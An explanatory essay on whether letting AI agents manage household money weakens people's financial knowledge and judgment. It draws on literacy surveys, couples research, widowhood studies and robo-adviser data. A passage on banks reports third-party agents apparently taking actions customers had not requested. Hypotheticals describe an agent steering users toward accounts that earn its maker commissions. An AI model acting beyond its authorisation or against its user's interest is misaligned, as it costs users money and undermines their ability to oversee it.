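# Does Delegating to AI Agents Erode People's Own Financial Competence and Judgment?

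## Financial competence and the ways delegation could weaken it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as paying a bill or moving money between accounts, as well as answering questions. People who use one for personal finance are delegating, which means letting another person or a system do a task or make a decision they would otherwise handle themselves. People delegated financial tasks long before AI. In many couples, one partner does the paperwork. Banks pay recurring bills automatically, and robo-advisers use algorithms to recommend or manage investment portfolios. An AI agent could take over all of these jobs at once, including for people who could never have afforded a human adviser.

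People who hand over financial tasks to an AI agent may lose the knowledge and judgment they need to supervise it or manage without it. Nobody seems to have followed households with AI agents for long enough to find out. The available evidence comes from related cases, including couples, robo-adviser customers, airline pilots, drivers with satellite navigation and volunteers in short experiments with AI assistants. How well each case applies to managing money depends on which ability we expect delegation to damage.

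### What a household still has to know

A hypothetical couple, Ana and Ben, have an agent that pays their bills, moves their $20,000 of savings to whichever account offers a better rate, and rebalances their investments every quarter. To rebalance, it sells some of what has risen and buys what has lagged, keeping shares at 60% of the total. Neither Ana nor Ben has logged in to the bank's website since last winter. Most months the arrangement works well, probably better than when Ben did these tasks.

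Now the agent proposes moving the couple's $20,000 in savings from an account that pays 3.5% to one that pays 4.5% for three months and 1% after that. Ana only has to know what an interest rate is to see the appeal of 4.5%, which would earn $200 more over a full year. But if the money stays in the new account after the rate drops, the couple earns about $375 over the year instead of $700. Someone has to find the time limit in the terms, or at least know that offers like this tend to have one. And if the agent stops working in the week the rate drops, someone has to log in and move the money.

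Financial competence is the knowledge, skill and judgment a person can bring to money decisions without help. Financial literacy is the knowledge, such as what an interest rate is and how interest compounds. Practical skill is being able to make a transfer, read a statement or dispute a charge. Financial judgment is the ability to tell a good financial proposal from a bad one, including when it comes from an adviser or an AI agent.

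Researchers mostly measure financial literacy because it is easy to test in a survey. The standard test has three questions, known as the Big Three. The scores below come from *Financial Capability in the United States* (Lin, Bumcrot et al., 2025), which is based on a 2024 survey of 25,539 American adults for the foundation of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator.

| Concept | The question, in short | Answer | Correct in 2009 | Correct in 2024 | "Don't know" in 2024 |
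|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | $100 earns 2% a year. After five years, is the balance more than $102, exactly $102 or less? | More | 78% | 69% | 16% |
| Inflation | Savings earn 1% and prices rise 2%. After a year, does the money buy more, the same or less? | Less | 65% | 58% | 23% |
| Diversification | True or false: one company's shares are usually safer than a mutual fund of shares. | False | 53% | 41% | 47% |

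*Measuring Financial Literacy with the Big Three* (Kaiser, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) found that the three-question quiz performs about as well as a five-question version, and that its questions work consistently across countries and demographic groups. Lusardi and her co-author Mitchell designed the quiz. Scores on a longer test are also low. Yakoboski, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *A decade of tracking financial literacy in America*, asked 3,602 adults 28 questions in January 2026. The average respondent got 47% right, and the average for Gen Z, the adults born from 1997 on, was 38%.

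Many people therefore have little financial competence to lose, at least of the kind that quizzes measure. For them, it may be more relevant to compare an agent's decisions with their own rather poor ones. One of the 28 questions comes close to testing judgment. It asked which of three pieces of investment advice was inappropriate, and only 46% of respondents correctly chose a fund of small start-up businesses for a 75-year-old retiree. People also overrate their financial knowledge, which leaves them poorly prepared to supervise financial decisions, with or without AI. In the FINRA survey, 64% rated their own knowledge highly, but fewer than half of them answered the diversification question correctly.

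### Four ways to lose control of the money

Cognitive offloading is the use of an outside aid, such as a shopping list, to reduce one's own mental work. It is ordinary and mostly harmless. People fear several kinds of harm from it, and evidence for one kind is often not evidence for another.

Ben ran the accounts for fifteen years before delegating them to the agent. He knew which bills fell in which month and could recognise an introductory rate at a glance. If he can no longer do this after five years of delegating, that is skill atrophy, the decline of a skill through lack of practice. To demonstrate it, a researcher would test people like Ben before they delegate and again years later, without the agent. The second test is called a withdrawal test. The researcher would also need a comparison group who kept doing the work, because ageing could also explain a decline.

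Comparing AI users with non-users at a single point in time would be a misleading way to judge how delegation affects financial competence. Yakoboski and colleagues found that 22% of adults with very high financial literacy scores use AI at least occasionally to help manage their finances, compared with 8% of those with very low scores. This is probably because people who already know about money are quicker to try the tools, rather than because using AI increases their knowledge.

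Ben and Ana's daughter Clara is nineteen, and the agent has handled her account since she opened it, so she never learned to do it herself. A before-and-after test would find no harm because she had no earlier skill to lose. Researchers would have to compare her with similar young people who handled their own money, over enough years for the others to have learned something. The survey data cannot settle this. Baby boomers score higher than Gen Z, 54% against 38%, but Yakoboski and colleagues warn that ten years of surveying different people each time cannot separate the effect of growing older from the effect of being born earlier. If the gap reflects decades of paying mortgages and comparing insurance policies, Clara's generation may not close it by ageing alone. In 2026, 20% of Gen Z already used AI at least occasionally to help manage their finances, four times the share among baby boomers.

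People can keep their financial knowledge and still fall into automation complacency, which is checking an automated system too little because it usually works. Suppose Ben's agent has paid his car insurance premium twice a month, instead of once, since spring. He would see the error immediately if he opened the monthly summary, but he hasn't opened one since March. A quiz on financial knowledge would not detect this lapse. Researchers could detect it with a seeded-error test, in which they slip known, harmless errors into an agent's proposals and record whether the user catches them.

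Automation bias is following an automated recommendation even though the user has evidence that contradicts it. For example, Ana reads the terms of the new savings account, sees that the rate falls after three months, and still approves the transfer because the agent recommended it. To test for this bias, an experiment has to give people both the recommendation and the contrary evidence, then compare their choices with those of people who saw only the evidence. Otherwise, a wrong answer might just mean that the participant didn't know better.

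These distinctions affect which remedies would help. A refresher course might help Ben with his rusty skills, but it would do nothing about the summaries he doesn't open. The effects can also reinforce each other. A person who has lost the ability to weigh a savings offer, or never had it, has little to go on besides the recommendation, so atrophy today could look like automation bias in a few years.

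### Knowledge as a stock that fades

Economists have a simple way to describe the slow part of this process. Lusardi, Michaud and Mitchell (2014), in *Optimal Financial Knowledge and Wealth Inequality*, treat financial knowledge like a machine that wears out unless its owner maintains it. In slightly different notation, their equation is:

K(next year) = (1 − d) × K(this year) + new learning

K is the amount a person knows, and d is the share of it that fades each year. In this account, knowledge fades because people forget and because some of what they remember becomes obsolete as new financial products appear.

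In an invented example, Ben starts with 100 units of knowledge, loses 5% of it each year and learns nothing new. He has 95 units after one year, about 90 after two and about 60 after ten (100 × 0.95¹⁰ = 59.9). Learning five units a year would have kept him at 100. Clara, who forgets at the same rate, starts from zero and would reach about 40 after ten years if she learned five units a year. If she delegates everything and learns nothing, she stays at zero, so the equation shows no decline.

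The rate at which financial knowledge fades is mostly guesswork. Lusardi and colleagues use 6% a year and acknowledge that they have little evidence for it. They rely on a 1984 study in which undergraduates lost 4 to 10% of their economics knowledge annually, and a 1976 estimate that work skills in general depreciate by 3 to 7%. Neither concerns household finance. After a decade, Ben would keep about 66 of his 100 units at 4% but only 35 at 10%. A single constant rate is also a simplification, since knowing that inflation reduces the value of savings probably lasts longer than remembering where to find the transfer form on the bank's website, though even lessons from financial-education courses fade.

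If an agent does weaken financial competence, it would do so by reducing the "new learning" term. In the basic version of the model, people deliberately spend time and money to acquire knowledge, but households presumably learned much of what they know about money by dealing with it. The FINRA survey contains a hint of this. Between 2021 and 2024, after a burst of high inflation, the share of adults under 35 who answered the inflation question correctly rose from 34% to 44%, while the share stayed at 72% among those aged 55 and over. Lin and colleagues read this as support for the idea that people learn how inflation affects purchasing power by living through it. This is only a correlation, but the explanation is plausible. If people do learn this way, an agent that handles their money for them would also take away chances to learn.

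Letting financial knowledge fade can be a reasonable choice. In the model, learning is costly and gets more expensive the more a person tries to learn in a year. The benefit is a better return on savings, so people with little to save gain little. Lusardi and colleagues simulated 5,000 lives from age 25 on these assumptions and found that staying uninformed was the best available choice for 54% of those who had not finished high school and 21% of those with at least some college. Even the well-informed let their knowledge decline after about 65, when they have fewer years left to profit from it.

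The model doesn't include AI agents, but it is fairly obvious how to add them. If an agent gets Ben a good return regardless of what he knows, his own knowledge earns him much less, and he should maintain less of it. People stopped doing long division for the same reason, and few regret it.

Delegation becomes a problem for Ben if the agent fails, if he loses access to it, or if it works in someone else's interest, and each case requires a different part of his competence. To catch a failure, he has to be checking the agent's work and know roughly what the figures should be. If he loses access, he has to be able to do the job himself. If the agent steers him toward accounts that pay its maker a commission, he needs judgment to notice, because everything will appear to be working.

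Retained knowledge can be thought of as insurance against these events. Suppose a serious failure has a 2% chance of happening in any year and would cost the couple $3,000 more if Ben had let his knowledge go. Keeping up his knowledge is then worth $60 a year. If that takes him ten hours a year, he is working for $6 an hour, and it would be reasonable to stop. I would trust this calculation for failures that are easy to notice, like a bounced mortgage payment. It works much less well for a biased agent. If the agent keeps the savings in an account that pays half a percentage point less than the best one, the couple loses $100 a year and nothing alerts them. They will underestimate the chance of this because they have lost the judgment they would need to notice it.

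Lusardi and colleagues doubt that advice can simply replace financial knowledge. Fewer than a third of American households consult a financial adviser, and those that do tend to know more already. Among college graduates, 45% use professional advice, compared with 11% of people who did not finish high school. People without financial knowledge also have trouble getting good advice. On this view, knowledge and advice are complements, and a household that loses its financial knowledge gets less out of advice. But human advisers cost money, and a cheap AI agent may reach people who never had one, so this pattern might not hold.

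### How far people have delegated

*From Information to Delegation* (Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues, 2026) provides the best count of what people ask AI to do with their money. It draws on 1.5 million prompts that 6,304 people in the United States and India sent to ChatGPT and Gemini between August and October 2025. The researchers split the histories into single-topic conversations, picked out those about financial services, and sorted them by how much authority the user gave the AI. "Inform" covers requests for facts or explanations, such as how compound interest works. "Shape" covers requests for analysis or advice that could influence a choice, such as whether to refinance a mortgage. "Act" covers requests for the AI to carry something out. One of the paper's examples, finding the best savings account and moving the money there, could be Ana and Ben's standing instruction.

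| Share of financial conversations | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | 63.5% | 72.1% |
| Shape | 58.6% | 49.7% |
| Act | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because one conversation can contain several kinds of request. Half of the American users and 44% of the Indian users had at least one financial conversation in the three months. About twenty Americans and fifteen Indians asked for any kind of action, and almost all of them wanted help with budgeting or tracking under specific instructions. Requests that left the AI free to decide what to do and then do it rounded to zero in both countries.

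There are several reasons not to rely on the exact figures. The participants were paid volunteers and mostly young, with 58% of the Americans and 89% of the Indians between 18 and 34. All the authors work at Stripe Partners, a consultancy. The software that labelled the conversations was mediocre at telling the twelve types of request apart, and the team trained it on mostly synthetic examples because real requests for action were so scarce. Still, even if the true share of "act" requests were three times the reported share, it would be below 1%.

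A bigger limitation is that the data predate the consumer agents of 2026, such as Meta's Muse agent, and people rarely ask a chatbot to do what they believe it cannot do. The finding about "shape" may hold up better. Users were already handing over part of the judgment in about half of their financial conversations, while still carrying out nearly every transaction themselves.

By October 2026 some people had gone further and given AI agents access to their bank accounts. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report that relies largely on unnamed sources, describes major American banks finding third-party agents in customers' accounts. Typically the customer had given the agent a username and password, which most banks' rules forbid even when the customer consents. Some agents appeared to take steps nobody had asked for, and many banks could not tell whether the customer had directed an agent's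 actions. Morgan Stanley began blocking third-party agents from its platforms, though a spokesperson said the bank had not observed rogue agents there. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi also restricted them. The report gives no count of the customers involved, so it is evidence that this kind of delegation exists but provides little information about how common it is.

The restrictions mean that a household like Ana and Ben's could lose the use of an agent that works perfectly, because a bank has changed its terms of service. Most banks already permit read-only access or are moving toward it, which lets an agent see balances and transactions but not move money. Ben would then have to make the transfers himself again, which would keep him in practice at making them, though the agent would still choose the account.

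## Couples in which one partner manages the money

Ana left the couple's accounts to Ben before he handed them to an agent. When one partner manages the money, the arrangement often lasts for decades, so couples offer unusually long-run evidence on what happens to the person who stops doing the work.

Adrian Ward of the University of Texas at Austin and John Lynch of the University of Colorado Boulder ran the main set of studies. In *On a Need-to-Know Basis* (2019), they argue that people learn about money when they need to, and that a partner who handles it removes the need. If they are right, some of the low quiz scores in national surveys come from people who could have learned the material but had a partner who handled the money.

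### How partners grow apart

Ward and Lynch surveyed roughly 275 people, according to the journalist Richard Eisenberg's *Dangers Spouses Face When They're Left Out of Money Decisions*. The participants' relationships had lasted from one month to 49 years, according to *Is Your Partner Wrecking Your Financial Literacy?*, an article from Ward's own faculty, the McCombs School of Business. They reported how long they had been with their partner and how much of the financial responsibility they carried, then answered 13 questions about finance. CU Boulder's *Romantic partners lose financial literacy over time; here's how to stop it* includes some questions that Lynch suggests couples try at home. In one, a person owes $3,000 on a credit card at 1% interest a month and pays $30 a month. The debt never goes away, because the monthly interest is also $30.

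In a talk covered by Financial Planning's *How advisors can help couples avoid a super risky financial behavior*, Lynch reported that people's financial literacy scores were not statistically related to their share of financial responsibility during the first five years of a relationship. In longer relationships, people who ran the finances scored higher the longer they had been with their partner. Those who split the work evenly scored slightly higher with time, and those with little responsibility showed no gain.

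To check whether people who are good with money volunteer to manage it, Ward and Lynch surveyed new couples about how they had assigned the job. It tended to go to whoever disliked it least and was doing less of the other shared work, such as laundry. Knowledge at the start did not predict who got it. Other traits did, including age, gender and confidence in one's ability to find financial information, according to Derek Tharp, a finance professor who reviewed the research for financial planners. The link with confidence complicates Ward and Lynch's conclusion, because people who are confident about finding information may learn faster whether or not they pay the bills.

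Ward and Lynch's best evidence of cause and effect is an experiment in which they gave people in new relationships false feedback about how much their partner knew about money and health. Those told that their partner knew a lot about health but little about money were much more likely to learn and remember new financial information, even if they felt insecure about the subject. Because the researchers made up the feedback, natural talent is unlikely to explain the result. The experiment tested only the first step, in which people pay less attention to a subject because they think somebody else is handling it. It did not test whether thousands of such moments add up to a large gap after fifteen years, though that is a reasonable extrapolation.

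In the last studies, partners made financial decisions alone, such as choosing a car loan or a medium-term investment fund. This comes close to a withdrawal test, although nobody had tested the same people before they began to delegate. The partner with more responsibility chose better. The others did poorly even when they could read expert information first, and those who had delegated the most responsibility for the longest time were the least likely to read it. Ward and Lynch call this "double trouble", because these people have little knowledge of their own and are worse at getting it from elsewhere.

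This result is worrying for anyone who expects to look up financial information when they need it. But the participants still had a partner to handle their real loans and funds, so by Ward and Lynch's theory they had little reason to study the material. Someone who had just lost that partner might read it much more carefully.

### Decline, or knowledge that never grew

Suppose Ana and Ben each answered seven of the 13 questions correctly when they moved in together, and fifteen years later Ben answers ten. If Ana now answers five, she has lost knowledge. If she still answers seven, the whole gap comes from what Ben learned. Even then, she may know less than if they had shared the work, in which case both might have reached eight.

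Accounts of the research differ on whether partners with little financial responsibility lost financial literacy or just didn't gain any. UT Austin News reported in *Gap in Financial Literacy Widens for Couples the Longer the Relationship Lasts* that the literacy of partners with low responsibility "actually decline[s]," and Lynch said in his talk that people with no responsibility at all got worse. In WTOP's *Why Your Long-Term Relationship May Be Harming Your Financial Literacy* (2018), Ward said only that the other partner might get worse. In the abstract of the published paper, Ward and Lynch claim that low responsibility was not associated with increases in literacy, which is compatible with no change.

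Ward and Lynch compared couples at different stages and did not follow the same couples over time, so their design can't settle whether the non-managing partners' financial knowledge declined. As with the quiz gap between baby boomers and Gen Z, the generations may differ. If non-managing partners in long relationships score five, they may have scored five when the relationship began. Conversely, if older generations started out knowing more, similar scores across relationship lengths could hide a real decline.

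The gap in knowledge between partners could widen without anyone learning anything if couples gradually moved the job to whichever partner knew more, or if couples with similar levels of knowledge were more likely to split up and drop out of the sample. Ward and Lynch tested for role switching and for changes in the sample and found that neither explained the pattern. Tharp still objects that somebody who takes on all the finances probably differs from somebody who takes on none in ways that are hard to measure.

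The evidence from couples is therefore fairly good that people who delegate miss out on learning (skills that never formed, in the terms used for Ben and Clara), but weak that they forget what they knew (skill atrophy).

### Learning before widowhood

If people neglect finance because they don't need it, they should start learning about it as the need approaches. Hsu (2011) tested this prediction in *Aging and Strategic Learning* with older American wives. Husbands usually manage the money and wives usually outlive them, so many women can expect to take over the finances late in life. Hsu put the average length of widowhood at about nine years.

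Her model is a relative of the equation for fading knowledge, with a date attached. A wife who isn't managing the money gets no use out of financial knowledge until her husband dies. What a lesson is worth to her today therefore depends on how long she has to wait:

value today = value at widowhood × [β × (1 − δ)]^(years until widowhood)

Here β is how much she values a benefit a year from now compared with the same benefit today, and δ is the yearly fading rate, called d in the earlier equation. In one calculation, Hsu uses 0.97 for β and 3% for δ, so each year of waiting multiplies the value of a lesson by about 0.94. A lesson learned fifteen years before she is widowed is worth 40% of what it would be worth if she learned it just before, and one learned five years before is worth 74%. Since learning takes the same effort whenever she does it, it makes sense for her to put off most of it,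 but not all, because nobody can learn everything in the final week.

Hsu checked this against a 2008 survey of people aged 51 and over and their spouses. Both members of 224 couples took a test in which they judged 24 statements true or false and rated how sure they were. Only 16% of the wives said they were the one who knew most about the family's finances. On average, wives scored 0.37 standard deviations below their husbands (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread).

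The gap between husbands and wives was 0.04 standard deviations narrower for each year closer the couple was to the wife's expected widowhood. At that rate, an average wife would need about nine years to catch up with her husband, and the average wife in the sample had about fifteen years before she could expect to be widowed. Hsu calculates that almost 80% of wives would reach their husband's current level before being widowed. The relationship was stronger among wives who did not already manage the money and in wealthier households, where ignorance would presumably cost more.

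This again compares different couples at one moment. Hsu estimated the time to widowhood from life tables, so the women closer to widowhood were largely those with older husbands, and the gap could have narrowed because the husbands were declining mentally. The result held when she controlled for both partners' memory, reasoning and mental speed. She also used a second survey, which followed the same married women from 2002 to 2010. As widowhood came closer, these women became more likely to follow the stock market, to be willing to estimate the chance that shares would rise over the next year, and to be right about the direction. Following the market is a crude measure of financial competence, but these were changes within the same women, which Ward and Lynch could not observe.

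Blanton's *Older Wives Manage the Finances if Husbands Decline* describes a smaller study that measured something closer to practical skill. Researchers followed 63 older Australian couples for a decade and found that wives became better at specific financial tasks when their husbands' cognition declined. These wives learned in their sixties, seventies or eighties, possibly by taking over the work rather than by preparing for it.

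Hsu's findings also complicate Ward and Lynch's account of how one partner comes to manage the money. The spouse who ran the finances tended to have more education and to score higher on a test of reasoning with number sequences. Running the finances doesn't add to a person's schooling, so some of the gap between spouses in these older couples probably existed from the start. The generations may differ, or Ward and Lynch may have had too few new couples to detect a modest difference.

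The studies of older wives are the best reason to think that people can regain financial knowledge after long delegation. But the recovery is slow, and it happens while the person who knows the accounts is usually still around to answer questions. At the pace Hsu reports, a wife with the average knowledge gap who lost her husband after three years of catching up would have closed only a third of it. Hsu expects women whose husbands die unexpectedly to do worse financially, though she did not test this. Catching up with a husband also isn't always enough, since many husbands don't know much themselves. Hsu notes that widows as a group know very little about finance, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that most wives prepare in time.

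Even a visible warning may not prompt the other partner to take over the finances in time. In other research, Hsu and the economist Robert Willis found that when the partner who manages the money declines mentally, the healthy spouse eventually takes over, but often well after money problems have begun. Couples switched much earlier if they had retirement accounts to manage than if they received a pension.

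Tharp thinks people may worry too much about the delegating partner's quiz score. For a couple aged 25, he puts the chance of dying before 50 at 3.8% for the husband and 2.3% for the wife, and life insurance covers much of the financial damage. He thinks it matters more that the surviving partner knows where to get help. That seems right for practical tasks such as finding the accounts and moving the direct debits, but less convincing for judgment. Hsu points out that a widow who hires a professional still has to pick someone trustworthy and recognise when she is being cheated. In Ward and Lynch's studies, the people who most needed expert information were also the least likely to read it.

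### How far an agent resembles a spouse

When one partner leaves the money to the other, the partner who manages it learns. Tharp notes that the best-informed people in Ward and Lynch's data were those who carried all of the responsibility, so a household with one specialist had a more knowledgeable decision-maker than a household that shared the work. If the specialist hands the job to an AI agent, neither partner gets practice. The couple may still get better decisions than the specialist made, but neither partner can make up for what the other doesn't know. The evidence from couples therefore probably understates how much financial knowledge a household loses by delegating to an agent.

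A spouse also has a stake in the outcome, since Ben loses money too if he picks a bad savings account. Ward told Eisenberg that people assume a partner will stick around and wants the best for them. That assumption sometimes fails, most obviously in a divorce, but the finances of an agent's maker are separate from the user's from the start. Ana could get by knowing little about savings accounts while Ben was choosing them. If she relies on an agent whose maker earns commissions from banks, she needs more judgment than she did before, but she has gone fifteen years without developing it.

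The gap between partners in Ward and Lynch's data suggests that people in Ana's position mostly don't ask for explanations. She could have asked Ben at any time in those fifteen years about decisions such as moving the savings. An agent could be a better teacher than Ben because it can explain itself at any hour without getting irritated, but she would still have to think to ask. Lynch says that couples have no idea their financial knowledge is diverging, so nothing obvious would prompt her to start.

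The analogy is weakest on how the arrangement ends. Ana can see Ben aging. An agent may well outlast him, but its maker can withdraw it at any time, and a bank can block it, as several American banks did in 2026. In Hsu's model, the incentive to learn grows as widowhood approaches at a roughly known date. If an agent has the same small chance of disappearing every year, Ana has no more reason to learn this year than last, and she could put it off indefinitely. Losing the agent would then be more like sudden widowhood than expected widowhood.

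Losing an agent would usually be easier to remedy than losing a spouse who managed the money, though, because Ana could sign up for another agent the same afternoon. She might need only enough practical skill to manage for a few days and the judgment to choose a decent replacement.

A change to the agent could harm Ana more than losing it would, because she might not notice if an update made it choose worse accounts. The closest parallel among couples is a husband who still manages the money while his mind is failing. His wife tends to step in late, even though she lives with him and sees him struggle with other things. Ana could detect the agent's worse choices only from her account statements.

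## Robo-advisers and automatic bill payment

Whether Ana reads her account statements probably depends on whether something prompts her to. Some automated financial services need the customer's response before they can make a change, while others run without the customer ever having to check the account. Researchers have studied both kinds using records from banks, fund managers and an electricity company. These records show what thousands of customers did over several years, but they don't measure what those customers knew.

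### A robo-adviser that asks first

Bianchi and Brière (2026), in *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, studied a robo-adviser for employee savings plans in France. Each year, employees in these plans receive a sum as part of their pay, which they divide among funds on their employer's list. They normally cannot withdraw the money for five years or, in some plans, until they retire, but they can move it between funds at any time. Until August 2017, they made these choices without advice.

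The robo-adviser begins with a questionnaire about the employee's age, financial knowledge, attitude to risk and investment horizon. It then proposes a mix of the same funds and makes the switch if the employee accepts. After that it doesn't trade on its own. If an employee has agreed to hold 40% in shares and a rising market raises that to 50%, the service emails her but changes nothing until she logs in and accepts the correction. Ana and Ben's agent, by contrast, rebalances every quarter without asking.

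People who sign up for a robo-adviser may already be getting more interested in their money, so comparing their behavior before and after could overstate the service's effect. Bianchi and Brière therefore compared about 14,600 employees who joined with a sample of 20,000 who started signing up and then declined. For example, if logins rose by 0.5 a month among the joiners and by 0.2 among the decliners, they would attribute only the difference, 0.3, to the service. Logins in the two groups had followed similar paths in the six months before sign-up, which makes the comparison more believable.

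By this method, joining added 0.28 logins a month to an average of about one, and about four minutes on the website to an average of six. Some of the increase came from signing up, and without the month of joining, the increase was 0.14 logins a month. The login records stop in November 2018, fifteen months after the launch, which is too early to tell whether people were still paying more attention years later.

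The joiners also made 0.09 more changes a month to their mix of funds, against an average of 0.05. Almost all of the increase came from accepting the service's proposals, at the start or later. Bianchi and Brière found no significant rise in the changes that employees made on their own initiative.

Employees received an email alert in 8.6% of months, or roughly once a year. Bianchi and Brière knew the rule that triggers the alerts, so they could work out when each of the decliners would have received one. Employees who got an alert were 29 percentage points more likely to rebalance that month than decliners who would have got one. Market movements largely determine when the alerts go out, so a sudden interest in finance is unlikely to explain the difference. But people who sign up for alerts may be more inclined to act on them.

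The main results held when the researchers used other comparison groups, including employees whose companies did not offer the robo-adviser. They also held when the researchers predicted who would join from the share of colleagues who had joined. This second check is not conclusive, because colleagues can influence each other's investments in other ways.

Even the joiners rebalanced after only about 44% of alerts, and after only 22.5% during the falling markets of late 2018 and early 2020, when returning to the target usually meant buying more shares. When they did rebalance, they followed the recommendation about 85% of the time. They may have examined the proposals and found them sensible, or they may have clicked "accept" without reading. People's approval of an AI agent's actions is hard to interpret for the same reason.

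### The price of leaving people the final say

Joining the French service was associated with an annual return 2.6 percentage points higher, compared with an average return of 3%. Holding more equities explains little of this difference, which is still 2.3 points after adjusting for equity holdings. To separate the effect of the initial reallocation from that of later rebalancing, Bianchi and Brière compared joiners with people who declined the service but whose equity allocation was already within five percentage points of its proposal. These people had little to gain from the initial reallocation, and joiners still earned 1.2 points a year more. Nearly half of the benefit therefore seems to come from rebalancing over time, although the study covers less than four years of returns.

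The researchers then calculated that the joiners would have earned only slightly more if the service had rebalanced instantly and automatically after every alert. The paper gives the difference as 0.025 percentage points a year in one place and 0.054 in another. For an employee with the average €34,811 in the plans, that is about €9 or €19 a year.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep people involved in decisions about their money, but results varied widely around the average. One in twenty joiners lost at least 2.9 percentage points a year by keeping control, while one in twenty gained at least 1.3 points. Rebalancing is also less urgent than paying a mortgage, because a portfolio of funds can usually wait a few weeks for its owner to answer an email.

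Bianchi and Brière hope that keeping investors involved will improve their financial capability. This is plausible because someone who sees a correction every year might learn why shares drift from their target. But the researchers measured attention and behaviour, not knowledge. The questionnaire includes questions about finance, but they received only each person's overall score, which combines knowledge with age, risk tolerance and other factors. Brière works at Amundi, the asset manager that supplied the data, though the authors state that they have no material interest in the research.

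### A robo-adviser that trades by itself

Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services, the largest robo-adviser in the world in 2019, is more like Ana and Ben's agent. A human adviser first explains the plan. Once the customer accepts it, the service trades automatically and reviews the portfolio every quarter. *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising* (Rossi and Utkus, 2024) follows about 55,000 customers who managed their own investments until they joined between 2015 and 2017.

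Customers' portfolios became more diversified after they joined the service. The share in index funds, which track a whole market cheaply, rose from 46% to 81%, and the return for each unit of risk rose by 16%. Customers logged in on five more days than usual in the month the service began, two more in the next month and about one more each month up to the sixth. Logins then kept falling, and nearly three years in, customers were logging in on 1.5 fewer days a month than before they joined. That is a large drop, given that investors without the service logged in on 4.3 days a month. Time on the website returned to its old level within two months and eventually settled about 30 minutes a month below it, a saving of about six hours a year.

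Rossi and Utkus suggest that customers check the algorithm's work at first and stop as they come to trust it. They don't think customers lose touch with their finances, because logins through the phone app stayed above their old level. However, the app mainly gives a quick view of the account's value. Ana would notice from the app if her savings had halved, but probably not if the agent had moved them into a slightly more expensive fund.

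This looks like the beginnings of automation complacency, but it could equally be a sensible use of time, since a service that makes few mistakes needs less checking. Nobody can tell whether customers were checking too little without a test that plants errors for them to catch. Rossi and Utkus also call their results descriptive rather than causal, because people chose when to join.

Asking customers to act may keep them attentive in a way that trading for them does not, but the two studies are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Vanguard's customers also logged in more often during their first six months, before a slow decline, and the French login records are too short to reveal a similar one. The customers differed too. Vanguard's were 64 years old on average, with a median of about $400,000 invested, and had been doing work that they could hand over, while the French employees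 had been spending six minutes a month on their investments.

A study from India gives some support to the idea that customers pay more attention when a tool leaves them in charge. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019) examined a brokerage's software that designs a portfolio for the customer, who then decides whether to place the trades. Customers logged in more after adopting it, though some increase was inevitable because they had to open the software to use it. Those who had held only a few stocks ended up with less volatile portfolios and better returns.

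### The investments customers still manage

Many people let a robo-adviser manage only part of their money. If using one makes them better or worse investors, the change should show up in how they invest the rest.

In *Robo-advisers and Investor Behavior*, Loos, Ma and colleagues (2024) looked for this at a German bank whose robo-adviser proposes funds that clients can accept or change when they join. They had records for 4,488 people who were already clients of the bank before they joined the robo-adviser. The table shows the change after joining, in percentage points, for each client's whole portfolio and for the part outside the robo-adviser.

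| Measure | Whole portfolio | Part clients still managed |
|---|---|---|
| Share in risky assets | +9.5 | +2.1 |
| Concentration in a few holdings | −11.7 | −1.4 |
| Share of equities that are German | −10.1 | +1.0 |
| Share in index funds | +20.6 | +1.3 |

Loos and colleagues describe most of the changes in the right-hand column as positive spillovers, which would mean that clients learned something from the robo-adviser. But the changes are small, and the rising share of German equities is a change for the worse because it leaves clients more exposed to one country. Perhaps some clients felt free to buy familiar German companies because the robo-adviser was investing in the rest of the world for them. The study had no control group of clients who did not join, so market conditions or a growing interest in investing could also explain changes of this size.

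*The Effects of Robo-Advisers on Stock Market Participation and Household Investment Behavior* (Skiera, 2021) compared users of a robo-adviser at another German bank with similar non-users and found no sign that users learned from it. The service was fully automatic and emailed customers after every trade. It spread their money across funds covering several regions and types of asset, and it traded about 83 times a year, while the customers themselves traded 22 times a year. About a year after joining, customers' own portfolios were no more diversified than those of similar non-users, and any increase in their trading had disappeared.

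These customers had not become worse investors either. That is mildly reassuring, but on average they had entrusted only about a third of their investments to the robo-adviser and were still getting practice by managing the rest. People who hand over everything are the most likely to lose skill, and they have no self-managed portfolio for researchers to examine.

Skiera's data also include people in Clara's position. About 36% of the users who were already customers of the bank had no investments there before, and he argues that they were new to investing. The robo-adviser immediately gave them a diversified portfolio, probably a better one than they would have built as beginners. We don't know whether they learned why it was better.

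### Why nobody can say what customers know

Nobody seems to have tested robo-adviser customers' financial literacy before they joined and again a few years later. Surveys comparing users with non-users can't show whether robo-advisers change literacy because, as with surveys of AI users, the two groups may have differed from the start. In the year before the robo-adviser existed, future users in Skiera's data were already 18 percentage points more likely than other investors to own exchange-traded funds, a common way of diversifying.

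This kind of selection can even hide a decline in financial literacy. Suppose users start with eight correct answers out of ten, non-users start with six, and two years of delegation lowers the users' score by one. A survey would then find that users score seven and non-users six, and a careless reader would conclude that robo-advisers improve literacy. If the users are beginners, like Skiera's new investors, a reader could instead wrongly conclude that robo-advisers reduce literacy.

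Better evidence should not be hard to collect. The operator of the French service already asks people about their financial knowledge when they join, so it could repeat the questions every few years and also ask people who declined the service. Skiera mentions that some banks closed their robo-advisers in 2018. Testing the users of those robo-advisers on an investment decision soon afterwards would have come close to a withdrawal test in which people had not chosen when to stop.

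### Paying bills without seeing them

With automatic bill payment, a customer lets a company take what it is owed from a bank account each month. The customer has little reason to open the bill, so may stop noticing what the service costs. *Automatic Bill Payment and Salience Effects* (Sexton, 2015) tested whether people then use more electricity. According to ECD Online's *Consumers use more energy if they don't see the bill*, the study used billing records from 1994 to 2010 at Santee Cooper, a publicly owned utility in South Carolina. Automatic payment programmes began around 2005, so the records include a long period before them.

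Duke Today (2015) reported that households on automatic payment used 4 to 6% more electricity than other households, and that commercial customers on automatic payment used 8% more. For a household that would otherwise spend $1,500 a year on electricity, that is an extra $60 to $90. The households chose to enrol, so the estimate would be too high if people tended to sign up when their consumption was about to rise anyway, such as after moving to a bigger house.

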